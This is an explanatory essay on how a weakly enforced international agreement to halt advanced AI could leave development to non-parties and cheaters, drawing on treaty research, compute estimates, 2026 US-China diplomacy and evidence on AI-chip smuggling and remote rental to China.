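# Who Keeps Building AI When an International Agreement Is Weakly Enforced

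## What the argument says and the terms it needs

Proposals for an international agreement to halt or limit advanced AI start from the worry that some future system will be too dangerous for anyone to build, at least for now. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect such a system to kill everyone, called for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Milder proposals would cap the size of new systems or stop work for a few months. Each agreement is meant to keep anyone from reaching some level of AI capability, the *dangerous capability threshold*. People disagree about where that threshold lies, but the problem with weak agreements arises wherever it is.

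A state that has joined the agreement is a *party*, and a state that has not is a *non-party*. A party that breaks the agreement, openly or in secret, is a *defector*, and AI development that a party hides from the other parties is a *covert programme*. An agreement only stops the parties that obey it, so if staying out and cheating are both easy, the states that stop developing AI will tend to be the ones that keep their word, while non-parties and defectors continue.

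The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He warned that without tight global enforcement, the world would face "selection effects", in which AI development would continue, but "only in the least cooperative states who refuse to join" or in covert programmes inside states that had signed. A *selection effect* here is a change in who develops advanced AI, caused by an agreement that stops compliant developers but not others.

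The claim takes up one sentence of a working paper by Bostrom, which is mostly about when superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, ought to arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. His models weigh the chance that AI kills everyone against the roughly 170,000 people who die each day without its help. For many settings, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This analysis assumes that somebody can set the arrival date. Selection effects come up later, where he explains why nobody can and lists fourteen ways in which a pause could backfire. The list includes work going underground or shifting to "less scrupulous actors", and a treaty that leaves each party tempted to cheat while the others hold back. He puts no number on either, and he calls his sketch of the options "the merest schematics". The selection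 effect is therefore a hypothesis about how states and companies would behave. Readers who reject the paper's moral starting point can still accept it, since it does not depend on whose interests count.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom thinks the severity of a pause's side effects depends on who pauses. In the simplest case, the leading developer uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. This doesn't require setting up a regulator. The pause ends once a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to last forever, though the rival may also agree to stop if the case for caution is strong enough. But the lead may be very short. Bostrom thinks it is unclear who is ahead at present, and measures any lead in "a small number of months".

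A government can hold back the companies on its territory for much longer, but this adds bureaucracy and the risk that the moratorium outlasts its purpose. Bostrom considers that risk greater if the moratorium grew out of a mass movement against AI than if technocrats adopted it on practical grounds. An exemption for national security would shift the work from civilian to military hands, making it less open and increasing the risk that someone uses AI to seize power. A rule that permits advanced systems once they meet a safety standard might in theory be better than an outright ban, but Bostrom expects it to be hard to write the standard precisely enough.

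An internationally agreed prohibition might avoid the drift into military hands if it covers every new frontier system, with no military exception, and comes with effective *verification* (how the parties check whether everyone is keeping the rules). But such a prohibition raises a dilemma over *enforcement* (what the parties do to those who break the rules or stay outside the agreement, from trade penalties to force).

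If a halt were tightly enforced, there would be "no place where AI development could continue", as Bostrom puts it, and a halt that everyone meant to be temporary could become permanent. The institutions that enforce it might also grow into some sort of global totalitarian system. Under *weak enforcement*, a state can stay out or cheat with a fair chance of avoiding detection or serious penalty. A permanent ban is then less likely, and the selection effect becomes the concern instead.

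Both horns of the dilemma depend on whether AI work continues anywhere. A strict regime is hard to escape because the work has stopped everywhere, while a selection effect requires it to continue somewhere. Loosening the regime to guard against a permanent ban therefore almost necessarily allows some selection, but the two risks need not trade off one for one. A regime could be strict about the few sites able to train the largest models and relaxed about everything else, or it could be strict for only a short time. Bostrom suggests something similar for when American and Chinese projects are level, with both sides suspending large training runs for a fixed period and perhaps allowing inspectors to confirm that the biggest AI centres are idle. Such a deal would not cover third countries or hidden sites, but a developer that starts well behind can gain only so much ground in a few months.

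### The "honor system"

The worry is older than its name. Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re Not Ready*, wrote that if it were all up to him the world would pause at once. His ideal pause was global, had regulation behind it, and covered general improvements in AI capability, production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and the algorithmic advances that feed both. (Karnofsky worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

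He was much less sure about campaigning for a pause, because it might produce only a "partial pause". Some countries might stop while others did not, and many researchers would move. A ban might also cover large training runs but leave hardware and algorithms free to improve, so that progress would come in a rush once the ban lapsed or someone found a way around it. Or the rules might have so many loopholes that they amounted to an "honor system". In that case, the people most concerned about the risks would drop out of AI development while the less concerned raced ahead, and there would be even less protective work for each step in capability.

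Karnofsky's version sorts people and companies by how worried they are, which can happen inside a single country, while Bostrom's sorts states by how willing they are to cooperate. These traits don't always go together, since a government might refuse to sign out of rivalry, or because it dislikes foreign inspectors, and still run a cautious programme.

Karnofsky did not think weak rules were always a mistake. He guessed that an American law against training runs beyond the state of the art at the time would probably be good, even with fairly weak enforcement at home and no sign of enforcement abroad, because it would signal internationally how serious the threat was. He guessed that a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders, with spotty enforcement and a good chance of reversal when the other party took power. He had little confidence in either guess. The two cases differ mainly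 in whether the rule looks likely to last and tighten, so its initial strictness is not enough to judge it by.

### Moving, selecting and adding up

People arguing about weakly enforced agreements often shift between three claims, each of which can be true without the next: that work will move elsewhere, that different developers will do it, and that the world will be in more danger as a result.

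*Leakage* is the movement of restricted activity, or the inputs to it, to places the restriction does not reach. If a company rebuilds its data centre in a non-party state with the same staff and safety procedures, that is leakage, even though nobody new is developing AI. A selection effect can occur without any such movement. If the compliant developers stop and no chips or engineers cross a border, there is no leakage, but the only developers left are those who did not stop.

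An example with five developers and invented numbers illustrates total risk. Four work in states that are about to join an agreement, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The fifth works in a state that will refuse to join. It is careless, but so far behind that its chance is only 1 per cent per year. If the chances are independent, the total risk of a catastrophe is just under 9 per cent per year.

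The agreement takes effect and the four stop. Some of their engineers and chips move to the fifth developer, which speeds up, and its risk triples to 3 per cent. The least cooperative developer is now doing all the work, and the average risk per active developer has risen from 1.8 to 3 per cent, but the total risk has fallen by about two thirds.

The example's result depends on the numbers chosen. If the new staff and chips had raised the fifth developer's risk to 10 per cent, the agreement would have made the world less safe than doing nothing. The example also ignores that a developer with a low risk this year may have a high one in five years, when it gets close to the threshold. Whether an agreement makes the world safer depends on how fast and how carelessly the remaining developers work, compared with everything the agreement stopped. The argument often ends by showing that the remaining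 developers are worse than average, which is not enough to settle the question.

### Why frontier training has needed so many chips

Most ideas for verifying or enforcing a halt rely on the enormous amount of *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, that training a leading system takes. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well. This typically takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or word fragment in the text, so a model with a trillion parameters and some 15 trillion fragments of text needs roughly 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, one H100 would need nearly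 8,000 years to train the model, and 30,000 would need about three months.

The chips have to be specialised because nearly all of this arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, which AI chips do in parallel and far faster than ordinary processors. They also have to work together. Under standard methods, a trillion-parameter model can take up around 16 terabytes of memory during training. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it takes about 200 of them just to hold the model. The chips must exchange results constantly, so developers put them in large buildings with very fast connections and a power supply of tens of megawatts or more. It is hard to buy that much hardware secretly or to hide it, at least compared with hiding a laboratory full of researchers.

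Because newer chips are faster, analysts often count in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), a unit of compute equal to one H100. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls with *algorithmic progress*, which is improvement in the methods developers use. If better methods halved the requirement every year, the 30,000-chip run above would need fewer than 1,000 chips after five years, and a regime that monitored only huge data centres would miss it. Bostrom mentions the extreme case, in which a pause holds until dangerous models fit on consumer-grade hardware and nobody can govern them.

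### Diplomacy as of early December 2026

No verified halt on advanced AI development is in force anywhere, and no binding international rule limits how capable a system a state or company may build. Existing agreements concern communication, military use and company procedures.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan on 10 November, in remarks that appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan would not require either side to stop building any AI system. Bessent expected the two sides to share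 practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi spoke more broadly, saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets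 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Even with perfect verification, the military understanding would restrict only what armed forces do with AI, so both countries could keep training larger models.

They evidently intend to. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said on the same occasion that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. These restrictions on compute are binding, but the United States imposes them on a rival and accepts no limit itself.

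Inside the United States, the nearest thing to a common rule is a voluntary accord that leading technology companies signed at the White House in late September. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) notes that it commits them to internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight of their most advanced systems but creates no legally binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. On 3 December, officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls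 in place by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones limits how much compute a company may use or how capable its systems may become.

A stricter agreement has little official support in Washington. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. But Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on artificial superintelligence, VOA reported. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne lists tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

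## Which states stay outside an agreement

A government deciding whether to sign a halt weighs what it would lose by stopping against what it would suffer by staying out. A state with hardly any AI industry would lose almost nothing, but one whose leaders think they are about to win a race would lose a great deal. If that second state also trades little with the parties, they have few ways to punish it for refusing. The states that join are therefore those that would lose little by stopping and those that the parties can hurt.

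In a made-up example, three states, A, B and C, all build AI. Each time one of them stops, all three become safer, which each government values at 20 points. By stopping, A would lose only 10 points, because its laboratories are small, while B would lose 40 and C would lose 55. If all three stopped, each would gain 60 points of safety, so even C would be 5 points better off, and all three governments would prefer a universal halt to carrying on.

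But each government controls only its own laboratories. By stopping, C gains 20 points of safety and loses 55, whatever the other two do, so it stays out. B stays out for the same reason, and A joins alone. Now suppose states that stay out face a penalty worth 25 points. Joining is then worth 45 points to each state, so B joins, but C does not because it would still lose 55.

| State | Cost of stopping | Safety gained by its own stop | Joins with no penalty | Joins with a penalty of 25 |
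|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 40 | 20 | No | Yes |
| C | 55 | 20 | No | No |

A penalty above 35 points would bring C in, but real penalties rarely fall evenly. If C makes its own chips, an embargo that costs B 25 points might cost C only 5. The necessary penalty also depends on what C's government believes. If it thinks the danger is imaginary, its 20 points of safety disappear and only a penalty above 55 would do. The table also treats the cost of stopping as fixed. Once A and B have stopped, C could become the only state with advanced AI, which makes carrying on more attractive. (It might also relax, with nobody left to race.)

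### Small agreements and shallow ones

Economists studied this problem for pollution long before anyone applied it to AI. No outside authority can force a state into a treaty, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, looked for agreements that would hold without one. In one of his models, states settle together who joins, what members must do and how outsiders respond. In the other, states face the same choice repeatedly and can punish cheats, but only in ways they would not later prefer to negotiate away. In both models, when many countries share the resource, an agreement can do little better than no agreement.

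When a treaty's members cut their pollution, outsiders benefit too. The more the members cut, the more each of them could gain by leaving and benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own. An ambitious treaty therefore loses members until few are left, and a treaty that keeps many members tends to change little. Barrett later argued, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), that a climate treaty had to enforce participation as well as compliance. He thought trade restrictions might do both, but that restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy.

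An AI agreement has one advantage over a pollution agreement and one disadvantage. Barrett's result is worst when many countries are involved, and only a few can train the most advanced AI systems. But when one country cuts its carbon emissions, that helps a little even if its neighbours keep polluting, whereas if the danger is an AI system that kills everyone, one hold-out that builds it cancels the benefit of everyone else's restraint. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted an agreement to halt work towards superintelligence, concedes this point. It also expects partial adoption to produce a selection effect.

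A government that believed an AI system would kill its own citizens would gain nothing by building one while other countries held back. It would refuse to join an agreement only if it trusted itself to avoid the disaster or expected somebody else to build the system anyway. The governments that stayed out would then mostly be those that doubt the danger. This extends Karnofsky's sorting of developers by how worried they are to states. If the main danger is instead that one country uses AI to dominate the others, a country that stays out benefits directly from the others' restraint, so the ordinary free-riding problem returns.

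### What good compliance records prove

States generally keep the treaties they sign, usually without anyone having to punish them. By the 1990s a group of political scientists and lawyers had concluded that enforcement mattered much less than people thought, and that most violations came from vague wording or a lack of administrative capacity. If they were right, a weakly enforced AI agreement might work well enough among its parties.

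Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, thought the record of treaty compliance was misleading. They compared relying on it to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play without mistakes if it switches from Mahler to Haydn. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. A treaty's *depth* is what matters, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

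Their model of a tariff treaty shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each can punish cheating by suspending the treaty. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the same pattern should hold wherever states gain by cheating on each other.

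The arms-control record before the late 1980s fits the argument fairly well. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, but the United States was building no more of them and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Later treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic weapons made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that these treaties are awkward for their argument, but reply that nobody can judge how deep the cuts were, because they have to be compared with the arms production of a Soviet system that had since disappeared. This reply fits the 1987 missile treaty poorly, since the Soviet Union lasted another four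 years.

A halt would demand about as much of a country with leading AI companies as any treaty could. The understandings that Washington and Beijing reached in autumn 2026 demand nothing comparable, so even perfect compliance with them would be little evidence of how either government would behave under a halt.

### Do treaties change states or sort them?

A treaty's members might comply because the treaty constrains them or because the states that join would have complied anyway. To separate these explanations, von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions such as imports. Her data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly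 observations, compared with 76 per cent for states that had not.

Many states removed their restrictions before they signed, which makes the treaty look less effective. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before signing. With other measured conditions held equal, states about to sign behaved no differently from states that already had. The Fund's procedure helps explain this, since its officials usually persuade a member to remove its restrictions before urging it to accept the obligation.

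Some influences on states' decisions to sign and to comply, such as a government's commitment to open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein built a statistical model that allows for these hidden influences and concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own. She wrote that the Fund was probably better at "screening out bad apples" than at forcing good ones to sign. She found weaker evidence of hidden selection among the states that stayed out, and suggested that some of them were able to comply but had put off signing. Some states outside an AI agreement could also be able to comply with it.

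Beth Simmons, whose earlier study had found a much larger treaty effect, replied in the same journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005). She and Hopkins accepted that treaties screen, and expected them to, since a government that doesn't intend to comply has little reason to commit. But a government that signs in good faith may be tempted to break the treaty later, when its economy is in trouble, and the prospect of damage to its reputation can then keep it compliant. It may also improve its policies early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for improvement that came before signing.

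They also disputed von Stein's statistics. Simmons had estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, and von Stein's model reduced this to 13. They showed that most of the drop came from other modelling choices, especially how each study handled the time since a country's last restriction. They argued that von Stein's method would not reach the right answer even with unlimited data.

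Simmons and Hopkins instead paired countries that signed with similar countries that didn't. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, using countries with the same recent record of restrictions and similar economies and politics. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 43 points. Matching can't remove differences that nobody measured, which was von Stein's original complaint. Simmons and Hopkins tried to measure political will indirectly, for example by checking whether a country had opened itself to foreign capital or joined the world trade system.

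The size of the constraining effect is uncertain, but both sides agree that screening occurs, which is enough to produce a selection effect. If Simmons and Hopkins are right, an AI agreement would have fewer defectors than a pessimist expects, because signing would give governments a reason to resist later temptations to defect, but this effect would not reach states that never signed. A promise about currency payments is also very different from a promise to give up what may be a decisive military technology, so neither numerical estimate should be applied to AI.

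### Who goes ahead despite a threat

Adding a penalty changes which states stay out, as state B showed. The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions had a poor record of stopping nuclear programmes because the threat of sanctions had already deterred the states most vulnerable to them. After the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, leaders who relied on the United States for trade or protection could see that a bomb programme would put these at risk, and mostly did not start one. Only "insulated, inward-looking regimes" went ahead, so the sanctions that the United States imposed fell on the governments least likely to give way.

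Miller supported this with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple more had done so by 2014, when he finished his doctorate. In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller adds that the threat of sanctions can also stop a programme already under way, if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions.

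This is a selection effect in a policy that Miller considers a success. The penalty left a much smaller but more determined group of hold-outs. Someone who looked only at the remaining programmes would wrongly conclude that sanctions were useless, because their main effect was to reduce the number of programmes. An AI agreement with a credible penalty could turn out the same way.

Miller's mechanism works only if the parties can withhold something the hold-out would miss. For AI, that would mainly be chips, but the United States already withholds its best chips from China. Threatening to withhold them would put little pressure on China to join unless joining would end the restrictions. Miller (2019) made a related point about nuclear sanctions, urging Washington to provide prompt and meaningful relief once a state strikes a bargain.

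### Who could build without the parties' chips

A state's willingness to stay outside an agreement matters much less if the state cannot build dangerous AI. Advanced AI chips come from a narrow supply chain. According to MIRI, American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the chips' smallest features and come only from the Dutch company ASML. The fast memory beside the processors comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

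A state outside this chain can't easily replace any part of it. It could keep using the chips it already owns, but these fail with use and fall behind newer models. North Korea and Iran, MIRI's examples of how the world treats countries that pursue forbidden technology, are plausible hold-outs from an AI agreement. At present they would also be among the states least able to take advantage of staying out. North Korea built a nuclear bomb despite being poor and isolated, but it would have trouble getting tens of thousands of modern AI chips. MIRI thinks better algorithms could eventually make up for a lack of compute, but expects that to take a compute-poor state many years.

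ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100 equivalents of computing power, or about 14 per cent of a world total of roughly 20 million. The estimate draws on every source the newsletter could find, from company filings to reports of smuggling. A separate estimate, based on what Chinese AI models need for training and use, produced nearly the same figure. The uncertainty is still large, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

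How China would fare outside the agreement depends on where its compute comes from. Around 1 million H100e is in data centres abroad, and Chinese companies could lose it if the host countries joined the agreement. About 460,000 came from legal imports and a similar amount from smuggling. These chips are already in China, though the supply of new ones might end. The remaining 904,000 came from Chinese chip companies, including about 700,000 from Huawei.

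Without the foreign data centres, China would still have about 1.8 million H100e. The trillion-parameter training run described earlier needed 30,000 H100s for three months. Even if Chinese developers could connect only a tenth of their domestic stock, they could do six such runs at once. The largest runs may now need several times as much compute, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips perform as well as their specifications suggest. Nvidia also does not support many of the smuggled chips. China might therefore be unable to keep up with an unrestricted American industry, but under a halt that industry would have stopped. As a non-party, China would need only enough compute to reach the threshold eventually, and it is the only country outside the American-led supply chain that plausibly has it.

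### If the hold-out is a great power

The United States would be even better placed. China has 14 per cent of the total, which leaves about 17 million H100e elsewhere, and ChinaTalk presumes that Americans have some access to most of it. An American hold-out would also have the leading chip designers. It would be most vulnerable in its supply of new chips, because Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle join an agreement and stop supplying it. But all three rely on the United States for their security. Dependence on the United States made the sanctions Miller describes effective, and here it would deter these suppliers from punishing Washington.

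MIRI argues that an agreement can survive if some countries stay out, because a coalition that controls chips can deny them to everyone else. Its plan assumes that the United States and China join early, and MIRI says it is vital that countries with many chips join. The argument is persuasive for small countries but much less helpful if the United States or China refuses to join.

Neither government signed the 2026 declaration from REAIM, a series of international meetings on responsible AI in the military domain, although it demanded far less than a halt would. Their refusal is poor evidence of whether they would join a halt. Months later the two reached their own understanding on human control of military AI, so a country may reject a multilateral text and still accept part of what such texts try to achieve. But the refusal does show that neither government signs an AI agreement just because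 many others have.

American officials have been openly hostile to slowing down AI development. Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recount in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the part of their article that quotes him. Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen 21 months after Vance's speech, so the position has lasted. China has been friendlier to international rules. In July 2025 its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would provide a forum for cooperation but would not oblige China to stop building anything.

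Dodge and Hochberg think China likes arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They conclude that the United States should refuse any such agreement, deny China chips and move as quickly as possible. They offer no direct evidence of what Beijing plans for AI, and base their prediction on China's trade record and on German and Soviet violations of earlier treaties. But their argument can keep the United States out of an agreement even if it is wrong. If Washington expects a treaty to leave a cheating China as the only developer, it has a reason to refuse, and its refusal gives Beijing a reason to do the same. Fear of this selection effect can keep both governments out even if both would prefer a universal halt.

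A country that makes its own chips, or has a firm hold over those who do, can build advanced AI alone and is protected from most penalties for doing so. For now, a great power is therefore more likely to race ahead while others hold back than the small rogue state people usually imagine. Negotiators could write a treaty that takes effect only once both the United States and China have ratified it. Neither would then have to stop while the other stayed outside, but either could keep the treaty from stopping anyone by refusing to ratify it.

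## How chips, researchers and methods reach states outside an agreement

Any state that stayed outside the agreement, except the United States or China, would depend on leakage from member states for most of what it needs to develop AI. Even China has relied on foreign suppliers for much of its computing power.

The best-measured case of leakage comes from American controls on chip exports. Since 2022 the United States has barred sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have gained access to them anyway, by buying smuggled chips or renting them in other countries.

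### Smuggled chips

Smugglers usually start with a front company in a country where the chips can be bought legally. The company orders servers containing the chips, tells the manufacturer it will use them locally, and ships them on to China. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes a case in which warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and declared them as "adapters". In another case, employees of the server maker Super Micro allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors and a hairdryer to remove serial numbers, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*.

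Smuggled chips can sell in China for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and selling them there is legal. The trade continues even though some servers weigh several thousand pounds. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that one network got 74 servers to China before the coast guard seized another 56, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept inspections, but GZERO Media notes that the inspectors are often local salespeople, who have an interest in making the sale.

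Other governments have little duty to help enforce American export controls. Taiwan has not yet aligned its rules with Washington's, so its prosecutors have had to use other local laws, including the one against forgery. Singapore is investigating whether the cloud company Megaspeed made false declarations about its servers. But Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said "We do not enforce America's export controls", though he added that he did not want smugglers to use Singapore as a conduit, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

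### Counting them

The most detailed estimate of total chip smuggling to China is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the researchers estimated the total separately at each point and combined the results.

The diversion estimate starts from allegations in indictments and press reports in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. It lowers this total to account for false claims and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The Super Micro case, at about 141,000 H100e, and the Megaspeed case, at about 111,000, make up almost nine tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility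 that none, some or all of the missing 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. American officials announced no charges when they disclosed their criminal investigation, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

Epoch AI made its resale estimate by multiplying the number of black-market vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found 70 to 100 distributors in 2024 but had spoken to only a minority of them. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

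A simulation repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculated the total, giving a range of plausible answers. The diversion estimate had a median of 530,000 H100e and the resale estimate 700,000. Averaging the two, with more weight on diversion, gave a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is close to the higher estimate because both distributions have long upper tails, which push the median up when draws are averaged. Averaging also narrows the interval, so some of the apparent precision comes from the method rather than better evidence.

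The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's, counting only chips inside the country.

The diversion estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median assumption is about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. No one knows the rate for chips, so the researchers drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They thought investigators would detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

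The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to be detected. By a rough calculation, a total of 530,000 H100e with 25 per cent detected implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged smuggling really happened. If that was only a tenth of all smuggling, the total would be 1.3 million, and if it was 80 per cent, about 165,000. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true figure is above 300,000, but the diversion estimate alone isn't enough to establish that, since its 90 per cent interval starts at 180,000.

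Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk built on their work to produce an estimate for 2025. The table shows medians in H100e, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
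| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates of chip smuggling differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. ChinaTalk counted every chip in the CNAS estimate as an H100, although some were older and weaker, so its total includes 140,000 H100 equivalents for 2024. Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. One common Blackwell model, the B200, is worth about 2.5 H100s.

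Epoch AI also based its resale model on the CNAS work, so the overlap between the estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Super Micro case.

### Rented chips

Instead of importing chips, a Chinese company can rent time on them in Malaysia, send its code and data there over the internet, and get a trained model back. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times.

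The House Select Committee cites reports that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in South-East Asia and that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Those chips would equal about 90,000 H100e, three times what the trillion-parameter training run described earlier needed.

The total compute that Chinese companies use abroad is even harder to estimate than smuggling. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million H100e has a 90 per cent range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up known projects, then multiplied the sum to allow for unknown ones. It asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. It also doubted that Chinese companies could use this compute for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. Those delays would matter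 if a developer tried to link distant sites into one run, but they should matter much less if the whole run takes place in one data centre, as the report about Alibaba suggests.

Just before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to close this route, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

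The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company would need 40 sites, each just below the threshold, to match the 30,000-chip run, and the rule counts sites together if they are networked to work as one. The rule applies according to who owns the customer, so a Chinese company can't escape it by renting in another country. The company could still try to hide its ownership with a shell company, as smugglers do.

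Rented compute is easier to cut off than smuggled chips, because a data centre can disconnect a customer, but nobody outside China can recall a chip that has already arrived there.

### What export controls can show about a treaty

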